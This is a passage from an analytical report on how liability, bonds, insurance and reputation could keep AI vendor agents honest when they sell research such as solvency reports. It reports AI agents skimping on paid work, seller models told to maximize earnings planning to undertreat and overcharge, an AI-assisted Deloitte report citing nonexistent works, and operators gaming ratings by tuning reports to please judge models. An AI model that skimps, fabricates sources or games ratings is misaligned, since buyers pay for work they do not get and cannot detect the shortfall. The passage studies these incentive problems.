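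If the vendor knows that the manufacturer will show the report to its bank, the bank may have a claim too, but a stranger who finds the report in a resale catalogue a year later probably doesn't. English law has a similar limit. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors who had checked a company's accounts for its shareholders owed no duty of care to an investor who relied on the accounts to take over the company. Without such a limit, one careless report could expose its author to claims from everyone who read it.

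The manufacturer, which does have a contract, may gain little from these rules. Many American courts reject a negligence claim for financial loss if the parties could have dealt with the risk in their contract. That would leave the manufacturer with a contract claim, which the cap limits.

A Canadian tribunal applied the law of negligent misstatement to a chatbot in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. He could prove the error easily because another page on the airline's website contradicted the chatbot, but a buyer of a solvency report rarely has a similar source to check it against.

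### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products, even if nobody was careless. It counts AI systems and other software as products. According to a European Parliament summary, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

These product liability rules would give a buyer of research much of the protection that contract law does not. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect need only show that one was likely. Manufacturers cannot exclude or cap their liability by contract. If a faulty component caused the damage, the injured person can claim from both the component's maker and the finished product's maker.

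None of this helps the manufacturer in the foundry example. The directive compensates only natural persons, so a company cannot claim, and even a natural person cannot claim for purely financial loss. The directive covers neither information nor services as such, so it probably would not cover a bad report even if it covers the AI system that wrote it. It leaves contract and negligence claims to national law. A separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

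### Bills in Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue. Members of Congress have proposed several changes, most of them aimed at harms very different from a bad report.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The manufacturer is a third party in one sense, since it has no contract with the developer of the vendor's model. But a court might not regard a thin report as an action against the manufacturer, or as unintended if the operator had limited the agent to two searches. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release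 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a law for frontier models that includes civil penalties and lets states go further. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents liable, but only for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

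The AI LEAD Act is more relevant to bought research. It would apply product liability to AI systems, and a Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists broken express warranties among the grounds for a claim. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that claimants would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That suits a purchase whose faults may be discovered long after delivery. The manufacturer would still have to persuade a court that the AI system was at fault, and if the operator ordered only a quick search, the fault lies in how the operator used the system.

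Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft from March 2026 that would require companies that deploy AI, as well as those that develop it, to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. A vendor agent's operator could well count as a deployer. Senator Mark Warner's proposal would affect the buyer's side more, since it would have AI agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that it would also create a federal registry of trusted agents.

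### Deloitte's refund

A dispute over a report with AI errors shows how a buyer can get money back without a lawsuit. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The final report, dated July 2025, was 237 pages long.

Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department noticed the report's false references. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found them after the department had published the report. He came across a book attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of and whose title was outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He alerted the press.

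Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it learned of the problem from a journalist on 22 August and asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of that day. The journalist listed two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford and an apparently nonexistent article attributed to another scholar. The report also cited a real article under the wrong title, to support a point about software design that had little to do with the article's argument.

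Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. Shortly before delivery, its staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. They checked the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. Deloitte also wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department disputed this, saying nobody had mentioned generative AI as the cause.

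The contract made the final payment depend on a report that met professional quality standards, so the department demanded that instalment back and Deloitte agreed. The refund was A$97,587.11, or 22% of the contract price. Senator Barbara Pocock called for a full refund, and the Australian Greens complained in *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) that the government had to rely on whistleblowers and the media to uncover such problems.

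The department got a refund without having to prove a loss, or even that the conclusions were wrong. Deloitte removed the invented references and a made-up quotation from a judgment but left the recommendations unchanged, and the department accepted this. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports Rudge's objection that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a method. The refund settled the problem with the citations, but the department still had no independent check on the analysis it had paid for.

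A buyer dealing with a vendor agent would rarely be so lucky. Deloitte's report was public, its false references named living scholars, and one of their colleagues happened to read it. Only the manufacturer and its buyer agent would read the foundry report. Deloitte was also easy to find, and it had a reason to settle because it had won contracts worth almost A$25 million from the same department since 2021.

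The refund was a small deterrent. In the foundry example, a refund of 22% of the price would be about 1.5 points, so a vendor that saved 4 points by skimping would still profit even if the buyer caught it every time. Bad publicity probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did, and its chief executive apologised in a letter of 14 October. According to the letterhead (Deloitte, 2025), a scheme under Australia's professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability, so damages in a lawsuit over a much larger loss might also have been capped.

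### Chains of subcontractors

A vendor agent can pass parts of the job to other agents. Suppose the vendor pays a second agent 0.50 points to search the court records, and the second agent pays a third 0.05 points to translate them. The third leaves out the page about the pledged machines, and the manufacturer loses a 100-point prepayment.

A vendor that subcontracts its work normally remains responsible to its own customer, so the manufacturer can claim from the first vendor, the first vendor from the court searcher, and the court searcher from the translator. But if each vendor caps its liability at its fee, the translator owes at most 0.05 points, the court searcher 0.50 and the first vendor 7. The manufacturer bears the other 93 points of the loss. It can't easily sue the translator directly for a careless statement, because the translator never knew that anyone would use the page to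 decide on a prepayment.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegating a task must include assigning responsibility for the outcome. They worry that agents will carry out instructions that break no rule but make little sense in context. A misunderstanding at the top of a chain would then pass all the way down, with every agent serving as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They want agents to recognize ambiguous requests and query them or ask for human approval. The translator might ask whether to translate the appendices, for example. This would prevent some errors, but each question takes time, and an operator who profits from low effort has no reason to build an agent that asks.

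Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible actions. A firebreak is a point in the chain where an agent must either take responsibility for everything further down or stop and get new authority. The report is easy to revise, but the manufacturer may be unable to recover a prepayment based on it, so its firebreak should come just before it pays the foundry. A person should approve the payment if no vendor will accept liability for the report beyond its fee.

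Many errors start with the first vendor, which is another reason to make it answer for the whole job. In one of the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues traced, most errors in the final reports came from the coordinating agent. The first vendor also chooses the subcontractors and can check their work, while the manufacturer may not know they exist. The arrangement fails if the first vendor is an anonymous wallet with little to lose, such as one holding only 7 points.

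### Warranties on what the buyer can check

A vendor can guarantee that every quotation appears in the cited document, that it searched four named registers on a given date, or that it ran a particular model, though it can't sensibly guarantee that the foundry will survive. If the buyer agent has the logs, it can test such promises within minutes, without needing a court to decide whether they were kept. A warranty that every cited work exists would have made the Deloitte contract easier to enforce, because the department had to rely on the much vaguer idea of professional quality.

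The contract can set a fixed payment for each broken warranty, so that nobody has to calculate the loss, but courts limit how large the payment can be. English courts refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest, and American courts ask whether it was a reasonable estimate of the harm. A payment of 200 points for a report priced at 7 points would deter skimping even if the buyer caught only one case in fifty, but a court might not enforce it.

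Warranties also shift effort toward whatever they cover. A vendor that pays for every false quotation will check its quotations closely, but it may put less effort into looking for loans that nobody listed.

### Bonds

A vendor that puts up a bond deposits money before starting work and forfeits it if the work turns out to be bad. The deposit ensures that the vendor can pay the penalty, and it increases what the vendor loses if caught. Skimping gains the vendor 4 points. Without a bond, a vendor caught skimping loses only its payment of 7, so the buyer has to catch skimping at least four times in seven to deter it. A bond of 13 raises the loss to 20, so catching it one time in five (4/20) is enough.

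The vendor can't use the money while it is on deposit. If capital costs 10% a year and the buyer needs six months to see how the foundry fares, a bond of 13 points costs the vendor 0.65 points, nearly two thirds of its usual profit of 1 point. If the buyer catches only one skimped report in fifty, the bond has to be 193 points and costs 9.65, which is more than the price of the report. Bonds therefore work best when the buyer can find out quickly whether the vendor skimped.

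Vendors may want to use the same bond for many orders, but this makes it a weaker deterrent. Suppose one bond of 13 points covers ten hard cases, and skimping on any one of them has a one-in-five chance of being exposed. A vendor that skimps on all ten saves 40 points. It expects to lose 14 points in withheld payments and 11.6 from the bond, which it can forfeit only once. The total expected loss of 25.6 points is less than the savings, so skimping is profitable again.

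A larger bond also makes wrongful rejections more expensive for honest vendors. At a price of 7, an honest vendor can wrongly lose its payment in up to one of every seven deep investigations without losing money overall. If it also loses the bond each time, that limit falls to one in twenty. The buyer should not decide alone whether the vendor forfeits the bond, especially if the buyer receives the money, because it would then gain 20 points by rejecting a good report.

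### Insurance

An insurer can pay for bad work when the vendor has little money. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered failures of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began insuring against AI errors through Lloyd's of London. That year, several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

Insurance compensates the buyer, but it can weaken the vendor's incentive to work carefully. A vendor can profit from skimping, even when caught, if its premium stays the same and it bears none of the loss. Insurers respond by leaving part of each loss with the vendor, raising premiums after claims and inspecting the vendor's work. An insurer that covers a thousand vendors can afford planted test cases that no single buyer would pay for. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which is what liability is meant to prevent.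 An operator that lowered the search limit on purpose could therefore lose its cover, leaving the manufacturer unpaid.

Claims against vendor agents may also arrive together. If two hundred vendors run the same model and it overlooks a certain kind of loan, their insurer may face two hundred claims from one flaw. Two hundred human accountants would rarely make the same mistake in the same month.

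The manufacturer can also insure the prepayment by asking the foundry for a bank guarantee that repays the money if the castings never arrive. The bank loses its own money if it misjudges the foundry, so it has a reason to look for hidden loans. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless to get its money back. It also learns something about the foundry if the bank refuses or charges a high fee. This only works for losses that someone is willing to insure, which excludes most of the decisions firms buy research for.

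### What liability does to honest vendors

A vendor that fears claims may do more work than the buyer needs. Suppose the vendor is unsure whether a foundry is a hard case, and it loses 20 points for every failure. A deep investigation costs 4 points more than a light search, so the vendor investigates deeply whenever it sees more than a 20% chance of a hard case. The buyer gains 10 points from a reliable answer, so the extra work is worthwhile for the buyer only when that chance is above 40%. Between 20% and 40%, the vendor investigates deeply to protect itself, even though the buyer would be better off with a light search.

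Doctors seem to do the same. In a 1996 study of elderly American heart patients, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that laws limiting malpractice claims cut hospital spending by 5% to 9% without noticeably worsening patients' results. Later studies of other patients have generally found smaller savings.

Liability can also push a vendor to overstate risk. The manufacturer may sue if the vendor calls a failing foundry sound, but if the vendor calls a sound foundry risky, the manufacturer places the order elsewhere and never learns of the mistake. A vendor can therefore avoid most claims by finding "elevated risk" everywhere. Scoring its forecasts would expose this habit after enough orders, but lawsuits would not, because courts would hear only about the foundries that failed.

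Some vendors will refuse hard cases. In the model, liability produces a single price of 5 points, while a hard case costs the vendor 6. The model assumes that the vendor cannot turn the buyer away, but a real vendor can read the foundry's accounts and decline. Xu and colleagues cite related work in which providers deliberately offer too little service because of the liability they might face later. A refusal is some evidence that the case is hard, and the buyer agent can respond by offering 7 points.

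Buyers may also leave hard problems unsolved because they suspect the vendor of exaggerating. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2023) studies a single expert who is liable for the result and whose costs the customer doesn't know. The customer can decline to buy after hearing the recommendation, unlike the manufacturer in the standard example.

An example with numbers that fit the working-paper version by Li and Ouyang (2016) shows how this goes wrong. A minor problem costs the customer 2 points if it stays unsolved and costs the expert nothing to solve. A major problem costs the customer 10 if it stays unsolved and costs the expert 6 or 7 to solve, depending on the expert. The expert charges 2 for a minor problem and 10 for a major one. If the customer always agreed to pay 10, the expert would call every problem major. The customer therefore accepts only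 one in five offers at that price, so that lying about a minor problem earns the expert 2 points on average, the same as telling the truth. The expert stays honest, but 80% of major problems remain unsolved.

Verifiability helps because an expert must perform the major treatment to charge for it. Lying about a minor problem then earns at most 4 points when the customer accepts, and if the expert probably has low costs, the customer can safely accept half of the expensive offers. When high costs are more likely, experts give some customers with minor problems the major treatment, but at a lower price that customers always accept. Li and colleagues find that verifiability makes the market better off in both cases, because the gain from solving more major problems exceeds the cost of the unnecessary treatments.

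Adding verifiability to liability made almost no difference in the laboratory, where sellers could not hide their costs and buyers could not refuse a recommendation. But a vendor agent's costs are usually hidden, and a buyer agent can refuse a quote at any time. So even a buyer agent that can hold its vendor liable has good reason to demand a log of the work, particularly before it agrees to pay for a deep investigation.

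## Reputation when failures are rarely noticed

A manufacturer can withhold later orders, and the profit they would bring, from a vendor that hopes to sell to it again, without proving anything to a court. Whether this threat keeps the vendor honest depends on how much the vendor earns per order and how often the manufacturer notices bad work.

### What a repeat customer is worth

Suppose the manufacturer orders assessments regularly and never returns to a vendor it has caught skimping. The vendor earns a markup *M* on each order. It values each order at a fraction δ of the one before, because later money is worth less and the manufacturer may stop buying for other reasons. All future orders are worth δ*M* + δ²*M* + δ³*M* + …, or δ*M*/(1 − δ).

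A vendor that skimps once saves *S* now. With probability *d*, the manufacturer detects it and the vendor loses those future orders. The vendor therefore stays honest if

*S* ≤ *d* × δ × *M* / (1 − δ).

In the foundry example, the saving is 4 points and the markup is 1. If δ is 0.9, future orders are worth 9 points, so the manufacturer has to detect at least 4/9, or 44%, of skimped investigations. If δ is below 0.8, future orders are worth less than 4 points, and the vendor gains by skimping even if detection is certain.

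If the manufacturer detects only 10% of skimped investigations, the markup has to be about 4.4 points. The vendor would charge 6.4 for a light search and 10.4 for a deep investigation. The average price of 8.4 would leave the buyer with about 1.6 points, the same as it earns without any assessment. With these numbers, repeat business alone can't support honest work once detection falls below about 10%.

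A buyer that sometimes drops honest vendors by mistake must detect a larger share of failures, because a vendor that may lose the customer anyway has less future business to protect. If the manufacturer wrongly drops an honest vendor after 5% of orders, the required detection rate rises from 44% to 69%. Late discovery also weakens the threat of losing the customer. If the vendor completes ten more orders before the failure is discovered, the business it then loses is worth only 3.1 points today.

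These figures assume a private reputation, which only the vendor's own customers know. With a public reputation, the vendor can lose all its customers if one of them discovers that it skimped. A vendor with ten customers like the manufacturer would risk 90 points. Even if it skimped on ten hard cases at once and saved 40 points, a detection rate of 5.7% per report would deter it. A private reputation deters skimping much less, which may be why the garages in Schneider's undercover study did not treat likely repeat customers significantly better.

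### Paying extra for honest work

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, apply the same reasoning to firms that buy answers from language models, check them for false statements and resell them. In their model, a customer leaves for good after the first false answer. A firm that skimps saves the cost of checking, and the detection rate becomes the amount by which checking lowers the chance of a false answer.

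In the paper's numerical example, a model costs the vendor 0.05 per answer and gives a false one 20% of the time. If the vendor spends another 0.125 per answer on checking, the rate falls to about 10%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the vendor has to earn a profit of 0.19 per answer, or it would do better to skip the check. The price is therefore about 0.36, roughly twice the vendor's costs. A customer who insists on a price close to cost removes the profit that makes the vendor's promise to check believable.

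The model predicts more checking and higher prices in markets such as law and medicine, where more customers have a lot to lose from a false answer. In the example, vendors also switch to a more expensive AI model that makes fewer errors once these customers exceed about a quarter of the market.

Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that customers notice every false answer, so their model does not describe a credence good. If customers noticed only one in ten false answers, the same amount of checking would require a profit of 0.78 and a price of 0.95. Customers with a lot at stake would still buy at that price, since the answer would be worth 1.71 to them on average, but customers with little at stake would not, since it would be worth an average of 0.75 to them.

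### When a reputation makes advice worse

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which an honest mechanic's concern for his reputation can destroy all the gains from trade. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. There is a small chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine; otherwise, he is honest and wants what is best for the motorist. Motorists know which repairs he has done before, but not which repairs the cars needed.

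A vendor agent that recommends either a light search or a deep investigation can face the same problem. Suppose a buyer gains 1 point from the right service and loses 2 from the wrong one. One vendor in a hundred is dishonest and recommends a deep investigation every time. An honest vendor does so half the time, so each consecutive deep recommendation doubles the odds of dishonesty. After seven in a row, the chance that the vendor is dishonest is 56%, and after eight it is 72%. Buyers lose half a point on average with a dishonest vendor and gain 1 with an honest one, so they stop ordering when the chance of dishonesty exceeds two thirds.

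Now an honest vendor that has recommended seven deep investigations in a row gets another hard case. Recommending an eighth serves this buyer well but loses the vendor all later buyers, while recommending a light search harms this buyer but proves that the vendor is not the dishonest type. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the condition under which the mechanic prefers to prove himself, assuming that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. With these numbers, the vendor recommends the light search if it values the next order at more than 75% of the present one.

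The eighth buyer can work this out. It expects a light search from an honest vendor and a deep investigation from a dishonest one, whatever the foundry needs, so it does not order. Seven deep recommendations in a row would now end the vendor's business, so the vendor has the same reason to avoid making the seventh. The same argument applies to the sixth, the fifth, and so on back to the first order. If nobody kept a record of its recommendations, the vendor would give honest advice and buyers would hire it.

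*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the conditions for this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and everything the expert does to attract them must carry some risk of looking dishonest. The problem remains even if customers get imperfect information about whether past repairs worked. It disappears if experts who are honest regardless of their incentives are common enough. But Wolitzky explains that when such experts and crooks are both rare, it disappears only if the honest experts far outnumber the crooks.

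Forgetting old recommendations doesn't solve the problem. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, found that when customers see only recent repairs, a long memory still produces a bad reputation, and customers with a short memory learn too little to affect their choices. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when customers also have long-run goals. A manufacturer that orders often might accept a few suspicious recommendations to find out whether a vendor is honest. But this may not help if the vendor lacks skill. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) finds that an uninformed adviser's concern for its reputation can shut down the market even when the customer is long-lived.

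In the foundry example, the market would not collapse completely, because a buyer that pays 7 points for an unnecessary deep investigation still does better than one that buys nothing. But buyers can choose another vendor, so a vendor would lose orders if it looked too eager to recommend expensive work. A buyer agent that ranks vendors by how rarely they recommend deep investigations would encourage them to skimp on hard cases. It should instead test them on cases whose needs it already knows and record whether their recommendations were right.

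Experts may also reject useful tools to protect their reputation. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) reports online experiments in which experts could rent an algorithm that raised their diagnostic accuracy to as much as 90%, from 75% for skilled experts and 50% for unskilled ones. When customers could return to an expert they knew, skilled experts were much less likely than unskilled ones to rent the algorithm, apparently to show that they didn't need it. The difference disappeared when only one round was left. A vendor agent could similarly avoid paying for an outside check if buyers took the check as a sign of weakness.

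### Cheap new names

A bad reputation is only a threat if the vendor can't easily start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied strangers who meet online and can change their names for free. Newcomers, including honest ones, then have to accept poor treatment until they have built up a record, because dishonest veterans can pose as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that, if people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement produces substantially more cooperation.

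In the foundry example, a vendor establishes itself by selling its first orders at cost. If buyers always detect skimping, six orders at cost are enough to stop an established vendor from skimping and changing its name. If they detect half of it, 21 orders are enough. If they detect 44%, which was enough when vendors could not change their names, no number of orders at cost is enough. A newcomer still selling at cost also has little to lose by starting again under a new name, so buyers should give it only work they can check.

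A registration fee spares newcomers the waiting period. If buyers detect half of all skimping, a fee of 8 points per name makes skimping unprofitable. An honest vendor with many customers will earn the fee back, but one that expects only five orders will stay away. Friedman and Resnick note the same drawback and propose instead a certificate that gives each person one permanent name per market without revealing who they are. For agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator, because an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. An operator might still get a second certificate through another company.

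A vendor can also maintain a good reputation until an order is large enough to make cheating worthwhile. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) observed that internet sellers could build a reputation quickly "with the intent of cashing it out". The prospect of future orders worth 9 points can deter a vendor from skimping when it would save 4, but not when an order a hundred times as large would let it save 400.

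### A new model behind an old name

An operator can replace the model behind a vendor agent in minutes and keep the agent's name, so the old model's ratings help to sell the new one's work. Suppose an agent has 500 ratings with an average of 95 out of 100, and its operator switches to a cheaper model whose work deserves 60. After 50 more orders, each rated 60, the overall average is still 92. An average of the latest 50 ratings would show the drop, but only if buyers can recognize the worse work.

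Names can also be sold. Wolitzky describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which firms entering a market can buy existing brand names. Competent newcomers buy names with a middling reputation and improve it. Incompetent ones buy either names with a poor reputation or names with a very good one, which they then run down. So an excellent record may be a warning sign if the name has just been sold.

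Keeping the same owner and AI model forever would not guarantee good work either. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, a firm that customers trust completely can stop making an effort, because one bad result barely changes their opinion. If customers think the firm may have been replaced, they pay attention to recent results, which gives a competent owner a reason to keep working.

A vendor's effort also depends on whether customers notice its successes or its failures. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, whose 2013 model Wolitzky also presents, compare markets where customers learn from breakthroughs with those where they learn from breakdowns. When customers learn only from breakthroughs, a vendor that becomes known for uncovering a hidden loan can work less until its reputation fades, then work hard again. If they learn only from breakdowns, such as the collapse of a foundry the vendor called sound,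 vendors with a good reputation keep working to protect it, while those with a poor one may give up. Buyers should therefore be careful with vendors famous for one discovery when failures rarely come to light.

A marketplace could attach ratings to a particular version of a vendor agent and start a new record when the version changes. An attestation from trusted hardware would reveal the change. Without one, the marketplace depends on the operator to report it.

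### Ratings from buyers who cannot judge

Buyers usually rate a report when they receive it, long before they know whether the foundry will survive. They can judge whether the report arrived on time, reads well and answers the question, but a skimped report can do all of that. Suppose 97% of buyers approve of careful reports and 95% approve of skimped ones. Another buyer would need roughly 1,500 ratings of each vendor to reliably tell the careful vendor from the one that skimps.

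The vendor, however, can raise its ratings with little effort by improving the writing. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) warn in *AgentReputation* that agents can learn to optimize for approval instead of competence. If the buyers are also agents, an operator can test many versions of a report on a model similar to the buyer's and send the one it rates highest. An AI judge rated fluent literature reviews above expert ones, which suggests that this would work.

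### The registries of ERC-8004

The largest public experiment with reputations for agents is *ERC-8004*, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It defines three registries. One lists agents, one stores ratings by their customers, and one is meant to store independent checks of their work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May. They found no deployment of the registry for independent checks on any of the three main networks.

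| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row counts agents that declared an address where customers can reach them, whether or not anything answered there. Many other registrations had no description file. Among agents with a usable description, data, research and analysis accounted for only 7.3% on Base, 2.7% on Ethereum and 0.2% on BNB Smart Chain.

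*Sybil identities* are multiple identities that pose as independent but are controlled by one party. To find them, Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet had first sent each reviewer the currency needed to pay network fees. They traced these payments back to their origin and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source, excluding smart contracts as sources. A common source does not prove common control, because unrelated customers of one exchange or platform may share it. The table therefore shows the percentage of reviewers who are suspicious, some of whom may be genuine.

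The behavior of reviewers in the largest groups suggests coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same source of funds wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never used again.

A test that doesn't depend on the source of funds gave a similar result. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses, so the rest could not have bought anything through x402 in that currency. Across the three blockchains, 98.7% to 100% of ratings came without proof of payment or a link to a task.

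The standard prevents an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can still rate it from a new wallet. The median network fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. One rating can also outweigh thousands of others, because the standard permits almost any number as a score. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single score of about −155,000 would have lowered the average to zero.

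Even honest scores are hard to compare. Reviewers used the same "review" label for scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, and other labels recorded revenue in dollars or response times. The standard's designers deliberately left the labels open and expected other services to filter and combine the ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services had not yet fixed these problems.

Later data show many more registrations but still few independent ratings. ASPERN, a service that tracks blockchain activity, counted 2,358,039 registrations around the end of November 2026. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it had read, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer. When it contacted 2,088 computers that host agents, 279 responded successfully. Registration counts vary widely by source. An earlier ASPERN snapshot showed 941,317, while *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate,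 2026) cites more than 550,000 for October.

Some evidence suggests that ratings are not pure noise. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that more active agents had better adjusted reputations. This may mean that good agents attract more business, or that operators who pay for fake ratings also pay for fake activity.

### Tying ratings to payment and evidence

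Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the standard. Each label should have a fixed unit and range. Summaries should use a median and limit each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Reviewers funded from the same source should count as one, and every rating should refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task.

Using the median stops one extreme score from deciding the result, but it doesn't protect against a large number of fake scores. If ten customers have each given an agent 80 out of 100, ten fake scores of 100 raise both the mean and the median to 90. Submitting those ten scores costs less than three cents in total at the typical fee on Base.

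Requiring a payment makes fake ratings more expensive, but a vendor that buys from itself gets back everything except the marketplace's fee. Ling and colleagues found such circular payments on a large scale. If the marketplace keeps 5%, ten fake orders at $10 each cost the vendor only $5. A marketplace could therefore weight each rating by the fee it collected on the order.

Proof of payment shows that someone bought a report, but not that the buyer could judge its quality. A more useful rating would list what the buyer checked and found, for example that 21 of 22 sampled quotations matched their sources or that the report omitted a machine the buyer knew about. Another buyer could repeat the quotation check if it had the report. But the manufacturer may not want its competitors to learn which foundry it is investigating, so it might publish only the results and show the report to an auditor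 on request.

### A separate record for each kind of work

A vendor that writes good code may be bad at solvency analysis, and a single score doesn't show the difference. Chishti and colleagues propose a separate reputation card for each kind of task. A card gives more weight to recent work and to work that someone checked thoroughly, so an expert review counts for more than an automated scan.

They illustrate this with two agents that apply to audit a program handling $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, all checked by automated scanners. The second has completed only 50 debugging jobs but 30 security audits, 85% of which human experts judged successful. An overall score would favor the first agent. Under the proposal, the buyer ignores the debugging jobs and chooses the second, or demands a larger deposit from the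 first.

Nobody has yet tested the scheme in a real market. Using separate cards also leaves less evidence on each one. With 30 audits and an 85% success rate, the second agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. A card for deep investigations of family-owned foundries might have only three entries. A marketplace could fill the cards faster with planted cases.

### Limits on the money at risk

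A buyer agent can also use reputation to decide how much money to risk instead of whom to believe. Zhang and colleagues propose a protocol in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust to other agents it has dealt with. A buyer can pay an unfamiliar vendor only if a chain of these trust links connects them and every link has enough unused trust to cover the payment. The protocol reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback. Positive or neutral feedback releases it, and negative feedback uses it up.

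This makes fake identities much less useful. Suppose honest agents trust a group of dishonest vendors through two links of 10 points each. The vendors can create 10,000 new names and declare unlimited trust in one another, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through those two links, so honest buyers never have more than 20 points at risk with the group at once. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving an ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is acceptable for a $10 report but too much for a five-cent data request.

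The limit works only if buyers recognize bad work. A manufacturer that receives a skimped report for 7 points and doesn't notice will give positive feedback, which frees the 7 points for the next sale. The vendors could sell a hundred such reports for 700 points with no more than 20 at risk at any time. The protocol also counts only payments between agents, so it doesn't limit the prepayment the manufacturer sends to the foundry because of the report.

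## What changes when AI agents do the buying

Most safeguards only work if the buyer compares markups, runs checks and stops ordering from vendors that cheat. The students who played buyers in the 2011 experiment often did none of this and kept trading at a loss. Language models might do better, since they can follow the theory and do arithmetic without tiring. Two experiments tested this by putting models into the students' market.

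In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1, from November 2025. In both experiments, four sellers compete for four buyers, and the values match those in the foundry example.

### A single purchase between strangers

Erlei first had copies of Claude play buyers and sellers for one round, in 40 markets for each combination of rule and seller's objective. One group of sellers received no objective. The other groups had instructions to maximize their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximize the two sides' combined earnings.

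No Claude buyer bought anything unless the sellers were liable. With liability every buyer bought, and the market created the full 24 points.

The buyers were right to avoid some of these sellers. Without a rule, sellers told to maximize their own earnings always planned to undertreat and overcharge, and sellers without an objective often did. But the buyers saw only prices, so they also avoided sellers that would have served them honestly. Under verifiability, the sellers that maximized joint earnings sold nothing, even though they set equal markups.

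People trusted one another more. Erlei recruited about 300 people online for each role. Without a rule, 66% of the buyers bought, and most sellers charged honestly, although about 30% planned to cheat at least one buyer. The human market reached 61% of the highest possible income. A market with no trade reaches about 27%, because each buyer still keeps 1.6 points. Verifiability hardly changed the result (65%), while liability raised it to 84%.

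Human buyers were warier of Claude sellers than of human sellers. Without a rule, 44% to 50% of buyers bought from Claude, depending on what data it had received about earlier trades. With liability, 77% to 78% bought whether the seller was a person or a model.

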